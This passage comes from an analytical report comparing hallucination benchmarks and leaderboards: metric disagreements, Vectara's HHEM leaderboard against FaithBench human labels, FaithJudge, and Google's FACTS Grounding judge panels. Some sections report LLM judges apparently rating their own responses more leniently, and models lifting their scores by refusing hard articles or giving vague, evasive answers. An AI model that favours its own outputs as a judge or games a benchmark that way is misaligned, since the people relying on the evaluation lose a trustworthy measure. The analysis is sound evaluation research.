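Limiting the metrics to the source as evidence reversed the result on one dataset. Human summaries still led on four others, scoring 0.063 to 0.065 above the average model. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles about them, the human texts scored 0.689 and every model scored between 0.724 and 0.752. Liu and colleagues explain that journalists add true background that isn't in the paper. Those additions are still unsupported by the source, so the models were more faithful to it on this dataset.

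The web results on SciNews may be flawed because the human texts are published news articles, so a search for one of their claims might return the article itself as evidence. This can't explain the human lead on the other four datasets, which remains when web search isn't used.

Crowd workers who didn't know who had written each summary also rated the human-written ones higher for faithfulness, which is stronger confirmation than a fifth metric of the same kind would provide. But the order of the five models was less consistent, and none ranked first on all four metrics.

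### Two claim-based scores on scientific text

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, asked models to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts. They used two scores that start from the same extracted claims but check them against different evidence. OpenFActScore uses one survey paper or encyclopedia article on the concept, and VeriScore uses web search results. These are the eight models with both scores, where higher is better:

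| Model | OpenFActScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.661 | 0.728 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 0.656 | 0.662 |
| SciTulu-70B | 0.655 | 0.653 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.652 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.604 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.598 | 0.549 |
| Sonar | 0.580 | 0.548 |

The two scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 across individual paragraphs by six of these models. But they rank the eight models similarly, disagreeing on the order of 3 of the 28 pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.79). Much of the disagreement averages out over 2,500 paragraphs. The choice of models also helped, because Abu Ahmad and colleagues deliberately included the open-model pairs with the highest and lowest OpenFActScore, which are easier to rank than models in the middle.

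The three inversions involve Qwen, Llama and OpenScholar, and one of them affects the study's main question. OpenScholar, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on scientific text, scores lower than Llama on OpenFActScore and higher on VeriScore, and both differences are statistically significant. The table includes three scientific models alongside their base models, and only SciLitLLM scores clearly lower than its base model, Qwen, on both metrics. SciTulu and Tulu show no significant difference on OpenFActScore and a tiny one on VeriScore.

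The human verdicts aren't enough to decide which score is right. Annotators judged 958 claims by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. They agreed with VeriScore (kappa 0.27) almost as well as two annotators agreed with each other (0.30), and much less with OpenFActScore (0.05). But they mainly used VeriScore's search results as evidence, which favours VeriScore. They also judged no claims by OpenScholar or Llama, so there is no human ranking of the disputed pair.

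### What survives a change of metric

Large differences between models' scores are the most likely to remain when the judge changes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares Llama-3.1-8B with five versions trained to be more factual, using both GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b to grade answers to TruthfulQA. Changing the judge altered up to a third of the labels but reversed the order of only one of the 15 pairs of models. The two models in that pair were 1.1 points apart with one judge and 0.2 with the other. Two versions scored about 18 and 25 points below the original model with GPT-4o, and 17 and 28 points below it with gpt-oss-120b.

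Small differences between models can depend on the choice of judge. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found a barely significant difference between two models with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference shrank to −0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08.

It also helps to compare a model with itself, because differences between model families then can't affect the result. Kulkarni and colleagues did this by varying the decoding method, which had a much more consistent effect on scores than model size did. Greedy decoding and beam search, which favour the most probable text, generally scored better than methods that pick words at random in proportion to their probability. The difference between decoding methods was significant in 17 of 18 tests, although BertScore and K-BertScore didn't favour greedy decoding and beam search on FaithDial.

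Even a large reported difference can be wrong if the checker's TPR differs between the systems, as in the earlier example of copying and paraphrasing. Using several metrics helps only if they don't share that difference in TPR, and metrics that use the same judge and evidence may well share it.

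## Vectara's hallucination leaderboard against human labels

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has published a widely cited ranking of language models by hallucination rate since 2023. The ranking relies only on Vectara's own checker. Researchers from Vectara and several universities later collected human labels for ten of the ranked models, so the checker's ranking of those models can be compared with one based on the human labels.

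### How the leaderboard works

On the original leaderboard, every model summarized the same 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, with instructions to use only the passage provided. Vectara's checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scored each summary from 0 to 1, and the leaderboard reported the share of summaries that failed. HHEM is a classifier trained for this task. Its open version has 110 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for Bespoke.

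Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) counted only the 831 documents that every model had summarized, because some models refused some of the documents. In the version of 29 April 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.7%, while GPT-4o had 1.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.4%. One summary changes a rate by 0.12 percentage points, so models a tenth of a point apart differ by about one summary.

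Vectara has since changed both the checker and the articles:

| Leaderboard | Checker | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | HHEM-1.0, which reads up to 512 tokens | About 1,000 short documents |
| 2024 | HHEM-2.1, for up to 4,096 tokens | About 1,000 short documents |
| Late 2025 | HHEM-2.3 | More than 7,700, up to 32,000 tokens long |

A new version of HHEM can reverse a verdict. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a summary that names a director and writer for the film *Boyhood*, though the source passage mentions neither. The open version of HHEM-1.0 gave the summary 0.98, close to a perfect score, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26. Hallucination rates on the leaderboard also changed. GPT-4 led in January 2024 with about 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024). In April 2025 its rate was 1.8%, and 15 models had lower rates.

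### The leaderboard since late 2025

By 2025 the best models had similar scores, so Vectara replaced the articles. The new ones cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. The new prompt forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. A summary still fails if HHEM scores it below 0.5. Each model's rate now covers only the articles it agreed to summarize, so a model can improve its rate by refusing the hard ones. The leaderboard also lists the share of articles each model summarized.

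The first hallucination rates were much higher than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Vectara attributes the increase to longer and harder articles.

The new checker probably also helped raise the leaderboard's rates, since a checker that catches more errors produces higher rates for the same summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports that, on RAGTruth's news summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the unsupported summaries at every source length, while the open version of HHEM-2.1 never caught more than 37.7%. The size of the effect on the leaderboard is unclear, partly because Vectara's accounts differ on which checker HHEM-2.3 replaced. The leaderboard's documentation names the commercial HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues name the open version.

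The rates also rise with article length. Longer articles may be harder to summarize, but they also allow longer summaries, which fail more often. HHEM may make more mistakes on long sources, too.

The latest update listed in DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* is from May 2026, when the ranking still used HHEM-2.3 and the new articles. Vectara hasn't released these articles, so developers can't train on them and outsiders can't label a sample. The existing human labels are for the old articles.

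### Human labels for 75 difficult articles

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled ten models' summaries of articles from the old leaderboard. To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious errors, they looked for articles where five checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The checkers were HHEM-2.1-Open, two trained checkers from Google (True-NLI and TrueTeacher), and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as LLM judges. After removing garbled passages and many about sports, the team had 75 articles and 750 summaries.

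Two or three annotators read each summary. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. They marked every doubtful passage and gave it one of three labels, which the news item about the Eiffel Tower can illustrate:

- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither supported nor true. "The operator will refund all tickets" is unwanted.
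- **Benign:** the passage is unsupported, but a reader would accept it as true or sensible. "The tower first opened in 1889" is benign.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. "The tower closed for two days" might be questionable, because the source says only that the operator expects to reopen it on Wednesday.

Summaries with no marked passage are labeled "consistent". The others get the worst label any annotator gave. From worst to least bad, these labels are "unwanted", "questionable" and "benign".

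The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for the choice between consistent and unwanted, but only 0.58 when questionable was a third category and benign counted as consistent. Even specialists often miss errors when they read alone, and they still disagree about borderline cases after discussion.

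### The human ranking depends on which labels count

The table shows, in percent, each model's share of faulty summaries under three definitions and its hallucination rate on the April 2025 leaderboard. That leaderboard lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| System | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels | HHEM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 53.3 | 61.3 | 1.9 |
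| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0 | 54.7 | 68.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 3.4 or 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 66.7 | 77.3 | 5.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.3 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3 | 77.3 | 84.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 2.8 |
| Command-R | 68.0 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 4.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place when only unwanted content counts and falls to seventh when all three labels count. In 16 of its 75 summaries, the worst thing the annotators found was a benign addition. GPT-3.5-Turbo had only six such summaries, and it overtakes GPT-4o for first place when all three labels count.

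The narrowest and widest definitions put seven of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, although the annotators and summaries are the same, so a checker that perfectly reproduced one ranking would still order seven pairs differently from the other. The widest definition is the closest to Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support, because it counts benign additions, which are true but unsupported, as hallucinations. It is stricter than theirs in one respect, because the benign label also covers some logical inferences. A company that wants to protect its customers from false statements might prefer the narrowest definition.

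The labels also suggest that the old leaderboard reported rates that were too low for some models. Its 1.5% for GPT-4o corresponds to about 12 of 831 summaries, but annotators found unwanted content in 30 of GPT-4o's summaries of 75 articles. If all 75 articles were among the original 1,000 and no other summary had unwanted content, GPT-4o's true rate would still be 3%. The same calculation gives at least 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2.8% on the leaderboard.

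### Showing the judge labelled summaries

HHEM sees only the article and the summary. Tamber and colleagues built a checker called FaithJudge, which also uses human labels for other summaries of the same article. It works in four steps:

1. People label several models' summaries of an article, marking each unsupported passage and explaining what is wrong with it.
2. A new model summarizes the same article.
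3. An LLM judge receives the article, the labelled summaries with the annotators' notes, and the new summary.
4. The judge decides whether the new summary is consistent with the article.

The labelled summaries show the judge where models tend to go wrong on that article and how strict the annotators were. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, an article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant describes a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic", and Grok 3's summary leaves out "reportedly". The article also says there were no reports of casualties or leaks after an earlier explosion, but the summary says there were no casualties or leaks. FaithJudge failed the summary for these two changes and a similar one.

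To test FaithJudge, the team had it judge each FaithBench summary with the labels for the other nine summaries of the article in the prompt. They counted only summaries labelled unwanted or consistent, leaving out 151 of the 750. These are some of the balanced accuracies, with the best of three prompts for each LLM judge without examples:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summaries | 52.6% |
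| Bespoke, whole summaries | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o without labelled examples | 65.9% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7% |
| o3-mini-high without labelled examples | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini-high | 84.0% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, gained 15 points from the new prompt with labelled examples. No method without such examples exceeded 68.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gained much less. It reached only 60.8% as the judge in FaithJudge, about the same as its best result without the examples.

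FaithBench is unusually hard, and the gains are smaller on RAGTruth, where Tamber and colleagues compared FaithJudge with one standard prompt. Balanced accuracy rose by 4 points on answers to questions, 5 on summaries and 10 on descriptions of businesses. Checking without such help still appears difficult. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces *TRIVIA+*, a newer benchmark with very long sources, on which current checkers fall well short of a perfect score. A basic LLM judge is competitive with the other checkers.

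### What the accuracies imply for error rates

FaithJudge passed 176 of the 203 consistent summaries (a TPR of 87%) and flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted ones (a TNR of 81%). It also flagged 72 of the 151 benign and questionable summaries. In total, it flagged 421 of the 750 summaries (56%).

Tamber and colleagues went by the majority of annotators for each label here, whereas Bao and colleagues had used the worst label any annotator gave. By the majority labels, 53% of the summaries are unwanted and 73% have one of the three labels. FaithJudge's estimate is 3 percentage points too high if only the unwanted summaries count as hallucinated, and 17 points too low if all three labels count.

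HHEM-2.1-Open erred far more toward leniency. Its balanced accuracy and F1 score on whole summaries imply that it passed about 97% of the consistent summaries and caught only about 8% of the unwanted ones. If these rates are the same for every model, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.05 for HHEM-2.1-Open on these summaries and 0.68 for FaithJudge. If people found a 20-point gap between two models on these articles, HHEM would show a gap of about one point, which chance could easily reverse.

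This is close to a worst case for HHEM, because Bao and colleagues chose the articles partly because HHEM disagreed with other checkers on them. On RAGTruth's summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open has a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, which gives a factor of 0.29. But the model was trained on other examples from RAGTruth, so it may do worse on unfamiliar articles.

### Sixteen inversions against six

Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models (45 pairs) by the human labels, counting all three kinds, and compared this ranking with the leaderboard's and FaithJudge's.

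| Ranking | Inversions | Share of 45 pairs | Kendall's tau, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM leaderboard | 16 | 36% | 0.29 |
| FaithJudge | 6 | 13% | 0.73 |

A random order of ten models would have 16 or fewer inversions about 15% of the time, so the leaderboard's result is hard to distinguish from chance. A random order would have six or fewer only about 0.1% of the time.

Bao and colleagues describe the same leaderboard very differently. Their table lists its order for the same ten models, and they write that it generally aligns with the human rankings. Compared with the human ranking that uses all three labels, the leaderboard's order has only five inversions (a tau of 0.78), one fewer than FaithJudge's.

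Most of the gap of 11 inversions seems to come from the leaderboard's order. The two papers also combine the annotators' labels differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Bao and colleagues list Llama-3.1-70B third and Qwen2.5-7B seventh among the ten, whereas the April 2025 rates put Qwen third and Llama seventh or eighth. Those rates give 15 inversions with the newer version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and 18 with the older one, close to the 16 that Tamber and colleagues report. The order that Bao and colleagues list may come from an earlier leaderboard or a different version of HHEM. The leaderboard can therefore look better or much worse than FaithJudge, depending on which of its published orders is used.

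The leaderboard's rates are also too close together to give a stable order. With the newer Gemini, seven of the ten models have rates between 2.8% and 5.4%, a range of about 22 summaries out of 831. At these rates, two models must differ by about two percentage points before the difference is significant.

The human ranking is also uncertain because it rests on only 75 summaries per model. By the z-test that Godbole and Jia use, only 19 of the 45 pairs differ significantly when all three labels count. Of the 15 inversions with the newer Gemini, ten are between models whose human results don't differ significantly. The other five all involve a Llama model or Qwen2.5-7B. For example, people found faults in 68% of Llama-3.1-70B's summaries and 92% of Command-R's, while HHEM's rates for them were 5.0% and 4.9%. In the order that Bao and colleagues list, none of the five inversions is between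 models that differ significantly.

FaithJudge has two advantages in this comparison that have little to do with how well it would judge new articles. First, it judged the same 750 summaries as the annotators. If a model happened to write unusually bad summaries of these 75 articles, it would drop in both FaithJudge's ranking and the human one. The leaderboard's ranking comes from hundreds of other articles, most of them easier, and Bao and colleagues warn that their ranking on difficult articles may not hold for all articles. Even human labels for the full set might reverse the order of some pairs of models.

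Second, FaithJudge had human labels for the same articles it judged. If several models make the same mistake on an article, the judge only has to recognize it in the next summary. This is a legitimate way to rank new models on those articles, but it doesn't help on articles nobody has labelled, and it may work less well for a model that makes new kinds of mistakes. The judge also learns the annotators' habits, including their errors, which raises its agreement with them.

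Vectara has an interest in both rankings, since its researchers took part in both papers and it publishes both leaderboards. The result reflects badly on its older product but supports the newer one, so a comparison by an outside group would be more convincing. There is good evidence that labelled examples improve an LLM judge's verdicts on the same articles, but much weaker evidence on how many models the HHEM leaderboard puts in the wrong order.

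### Two leaderboards with different winners

Vectara also published a ranking made with FaithJudge, the *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), which covers 72 of the FaithBench articles and 439 sources from RAGTruth. In July 2025 it listed 46 models, some with hallucination rates very different from those on the HHEM leaderboard. Qwen2.5-7B has a rate of 2.8% with HHEM and 38.6% with FaithJudge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 4.4% and 16.1%, so Qwen has the lower rate with HHEM and Claude has the lower rate with FaithJudge.

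Part of Qwen's high rate comes from the added tasks, especially describing businesses, where FaithJudge failed 61% of Qwen's responses. But Claude also does better than Qwen on summaries alone. On the FaithBench articles, FaithJudge failed 39% of Claude's summaries and 63% of Qwen's. On RAGTruth's articles, it failed 15% of Claude's and 26% of Qwen's.

For another pair of models, the difference in tasks explains nearly all of the disagreement between the leaderboards. GLM-4-9B is ahead of GPT-4.1 on the HHEM leaderboard (1.3% against 2.0%) but far behind it on FaithJudge's (25.4% against 11.9%). Their summaries get similar results from FaithJudge, and GLM-4-9B falls behind mainly because it fails on 47% of the business descriptions, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1. A leaderboard based only on summaries wouldn't show this weakness, however accurate its checker.

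### Changing the judge

FaithJudge's leaderboard uses o3-mini-high as its only judge, although o3-mini-high is also one of the ranked models. To see whether this matters, Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's responses and their own. The table gives the number of responses that each judge failed, out of 511 per model:

| Model judged | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
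|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

The order of the three models hardly changes with the judge. Llama is always last, and Gemini is first except when Gemini is the judge, when o3-mini-high leads by two responses, so neither o3-mini-high nor Gemini ranks itself first.

The rates change much more. The hallucination rate of o3-mini-high is 5.7% with Gemini as the judge, 12.5% with o3-mini-high itself and 18.4% with Llama. All three judges had the same human labels, so labelled examples don't make them equally strict.

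Llama may be relatively lenient when judging its own responses. Compared with o3-mini-high as the judge, Llama failed 37% more of Gemini's responses and 47% more of o3-mini-high's, but only 5% more of its own. As a result, the gap between Llama and o3-mini-high shrinks from 41 responses when o3-mini-high is the judge to 16 when Llama is, which is no longer significant.

Three models are too few to show how much a new judge would reorder the full list. Many of the list's 46 models have similar scores. In July 2025, for example, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini at its low reasoning level had the same number of failed responses.

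## Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard and its panel of judges

Each of Vectara's leaderboards relies on a single checker, so that checker's biases affect every hallucination rate. Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard averages the verdicts of several LLM judges from different companies. Google launched it in December 2024 and replaced the judges a year later but kept the prompts, so the two panels can be compared.

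### The task and the score

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,719 examples, half of them public and half private. In each, a model receives a document, a user's request and an instruction to rely only on the document. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. They average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000, or about 20,000 words according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). The requests call for long answers, such as a summary or a comparison. In one example, the document is a study of pregnancies after the age of 40, and the user asks for the outcomes across three kinds of complication.

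The judges are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They first check whether a response addresses the request, and a response that all three reject is disqualified. Each judge then decides whether the response is grounded, meaning the document supports every claim that needs support.

A judge's score for a model is the share of the model's responses that the judge accepts, with disqualified responses counted as failures. The final score is the average over the three judges and the two halves of the data. A response that only two judges accept counts as two thirds of a success, because the judges don't decide by majority vote.

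### How each judge got its prompt

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge on 402 private responses that people had labelled, and kept the prompt with the best macro F1. The published error rates fit 406 responses slightly better than 402, with 344 grounded and 62 not. On that basis, these are the results for the chosen prompts, in percent:

| Judge | Grounded responses passed (TPR) | Ungrounded responses flagged (TNR) | Balanced accuracy | Share of all responses passed |
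|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.8 | 43.5 | 69.2 | 88.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7 | 54.8 | 71.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 75.1 |

People passed 84.7% of these responses. Gemini was too lenient and GPT-4o too strict, but the three judges' average pass rate was 82.0%, within three points of the human rate. The panel estimated the overall rate well on this sample, although Gemini missed more than half of the ungrounded responses.

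Using macro F1 to choose the judges' prompts affected how strict the panel is. With a prompt that checked each part of a response separately, Claude flagged 79.0% of the ungrounded responses and passed 77.6% of the grounded ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78.3%. That prompt scored 1.4 points lower on macro F1 than the winning prompt, because false alarms greatly lower the F1 for "ungrounded" when few responses are ungrounded.

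### Three judges, three rankings

The table gives each model's final score by each judge, averaged over the public and private halves, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.9 (1) | 77.3 (2) | 85.6 (1) | 83.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7 (2) | 78.6 (1) | 82.5 (3) | 82.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0 (3) | 72.0 (4) | 81.1 (4) | 80.0 |
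| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 (5) | 69.8 (5) | 83.9 (2) | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 (4) | 72.8 (3) | 77.7 (5) | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.4 (6) | 63.8 (6) | 77.5 (6) | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.4 (7) | 62.3 (7) | 70.4 (7) | 71.0 |
| o1-mini | 72.2 (8) | 50.3 (9) | 63.5 (9) | 62.0 |
| o1-preview | 69.0 (9) | 51.2 (8) | 64.8 (8) | 61.7 |

The scores depend heavily on the judge. The failure rate for o1-mini is 28% when Gemini is the judge and 50% when GPT-4o is. GPT-4o also produces the widest spread, with 28 points between the best and worst models, compared with 19 for Gemini. The formula for reported rates predicts this difference in spread, since TPR + TNR − 1 is 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Gemini.

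The judges' rankings are much more alike. Any two judges rank three to five of the 36 pairs of models in opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau between 0.72 and 0.83. All three have the same five models at the top and the two o1 models at the bottom. Most of the disagreement is over third, fourth and fifth place, where the final scores are within 1.2 points of each other and each has a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points.

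### Do the judges favour their own responses?

The models in those three places are also the judges, and each gets its best rank from its own verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks second when it is the judge and fifth when either of the other two is.

Jacovi and colleagues report that models generally rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. They don't explain how they calculated this figure, or whether it is in percentage points. The method matters because simply comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with its scores for other models' responses would mix favouritism with differences in quality. GPT-4o scores its own responses seven points above its average for the other eight models, but most of that gap comes from the two o1 models, which every judge ranks last.

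A fairer comparison uses only the nine scores that the three judges gave themselves and one another. The three scores they gave themselves average 81.2, and the six they gave one another average 78.5. In each average, each judge gave a third of the scores and received a third. A strict judge or a good model therefore affects both averages equally, so neither can explain the 2.7-point difference. Before disqualification, the difference is 2.0 points.

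This calculation removes the quality differences that all three judges detect, but what remains isn't necessarily unfair. A judge may interpret its own phrasing more accurately and raise fewer false alarms on it, so its higher score could be more accurate. It may also misread a document the same way when judging as it did when writing, and so miss its own errors. Human labels could distinguish these explanations, because the first would raise the judge's TPR on its own responses relative to other models' responses, while the second would lower its TNR. Jacovi and colleagues don't publish either rate by model.

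Averaging over three judges reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. If each judge adds 2.7 points when scoring itself, its final score rises by 0.9. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would all gain about the same, so their order would hardly change. A model from a company with no judge on the panel would gain nothing.

### Combining six rankings into one

The leaderboard also has a "fused rank", which Jacovi and colleagues computed with a Condorcet method. Each of the three judges ranks the models on each half of the data, giving six rankings. For each pair of models, the one that ranks higher in a majority of the six also ranks higher in the fused rank.

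These are the six final scores for the models in third to fifth place:

| Model | Public: Gemini | Public: GPT-4o | Public: Claude | Private: Gemini | Private: GPT-4o | Private: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.4 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 | 71.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 70.7 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 74.9 | 76.8 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four of the six columns, and Claude beats GPT-4o in four. Gemini beats GPT-4o in four, loses in one and ties in one. The fused order is therefore Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o. The size of a win doesn't matter, so Gemini's lead of 0.1 points over Claude in the first column counts as much as Claude's lead of 5.3 in the third. The method needs an extra rule when majorities form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, but that doesn't happen here.

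Jacovi and colleagues report that the fused ranking exactly matches the ranking by average score. For 34 of the 36 pairs of models, most columns agree with the average. The columns split three to three on the other two pairs, which are the top two models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and the bottom two (o1-mini and o1-preview). The match in those four places depends on how the program broke ties, which the paper doesn't explain.

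The match between the average and Condorcet rankings shows that no single judge's unusual strictness or extreme scores determined the order. It can't show that people would choose the same order, because both methods use the same judges' verdicts. For example, if all three judges reject correct paraphrases too often, all six rankings can put a system that copies ahead of a better one that paraphrases, and both methods would then produce the same wrong order.

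The six rankings also come from only three judges, each used on two sets of documents. LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, as Jev and GPT-6 Astra seem to have done on LLM-AggreFact, and a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make.

### Disqualifying evasive answers

Vague answers, like refusals, can improve a model's score. Suppose a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report. An answer that calls wind energy clean and renewable but not without challenges is useless, even though it may be fully grounded. The first check is meant to disqualify such answers.

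Jacovi and colleagues report that disqualification lowers the final scores by 1% to 5%. In their tables, the average scores fall by less, between 0.4 points for o1-preview and 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The winner still changed from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which led Gemini 2.0 Flash by 85.8 to 85.6 before disqualification, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which led by 83.6 to 82.9 afterwards.

In the private results, disqualification lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 6.4 points with Gemini as judge and 6.0 with GPT-4o but, unusually, by only 1.2 with Claude itself. The same responses are disqualified for every judge, so Claude must have already judged most of them ungrounded while the other two accepted them. Claude was the harshest of the three judges on its own responses here, which is why the estimate of favouritism is lower before disqualification.

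The check probably misses many evasive answers. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses with human labels. Their error rates suggest that Claude caught 37% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Since all three must agree to reject a response, the panel would catch at most 19%. It would also wrongly reject at most about 5% of the eligible responses, because GPT-4o rejected only that share. But a model that often gives vague answers could keep most of the benefit of doing so.

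### New judges for the same prompts

In December 2025 Google made the benchmark part of a larger set of factuality tests. Kaggle, which hosts the leaderboard, now holds the private examples and runs the tests (Google DeepMind, *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2 of the grounding test, which keeps the documents and requests but has two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different judging prompt.

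Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges on 320 private examples with human labels. The published figures imply that people found 252 of the responses grounded (78.8%) and 68 ungrounded. The table gives the implied results for the new judges, and for the old ones with the version 1 prompt:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 83.3% | 48.5% | 76.6% |
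| GPT-5 (new) | 72.6% | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 98.8% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 88.5% | 29.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 78.6% | 27.9% | 77.2% |

The new judges catch far more of the ungrounded responses, but they also reject many good ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the same label as people on 75.9% of the examples and GPT-5 on 71.6%. A judge that passed every response would match people more often, on 78.8% of the examples, but it would have lower balanced accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Flash (66%) and GPT-5 (70%).

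The change of panel also shifted the scores from overestimating to underestimating. On these examples, the average score would be 85.9% with the old panel, about 7 points above the human figure, and 70.3% with the new one, about 8 points below it. So version 2's lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

All three old judges did much worse here than on the 2024 examples. For instance, GPT-4o's TNR fell from 68% to 29%. The newer responses may contain subtler errors, or the differences in prompts may explain part of the drop. Either way, a judge's accuracy on one year's responses does not reliably predict its accuracy on the next year's.

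### Lower scores in the same order

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, lists FACTS Grounding scores taken from Kaggle in mid-2025, when the leaderboard still used version 1. Five of those models also have scores in version 2:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | 74.2 | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 69.9 | −15.4 |
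| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.1 | 56.1 | −23.0 |
| o3 | 69.9 | 36.2 | −33.7 |
| o4-mini | 62.1 | 29.3 | −32.8 |

The failure rate of o3 rose from 30% to 64%, although the requests and documents were the same. The five models stayed in the same order, and the gap between first and last grew from 26 points to 45. Judges that catch more errors should widen the gaps in this way. The settings of some models may also have changed between the two tests.

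This is better evidence of a stable ranking than the fused rank, because the two panels have no model in common. But these five are easy to rank, since the closest pair was 2.5 points apart in version 1 and the others were at least 6 points apart. Both panels also include a Gemini model and an OpenAI model, so they could share a bias.

The two judges in version 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third of the 15 models, with scores of 69.9 and 69.6. Gemini 3 Pro came next with 69.0, while GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, scored only 50.0. GPT-5 may be much better at this task, or it may have favoured itself as a judge. Cheng and colleagues give only the average of the two judges' scores, so readers can't compare the scores judges gave themselves with other scores, as they can for version 1. Any favouritism by one judge also has more influence than it would with three judges, because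 half of it reaches the final score.

Google has an interest in the result too. It built the benchmark, and its models took the top three places in version 1 and the top two in version 2. GPT-4o's verdicts also put two Gemini models first in version 1, so a Gemini judge favouring its own family can't fully explain Google's lead.

### The leaderboard in 2026

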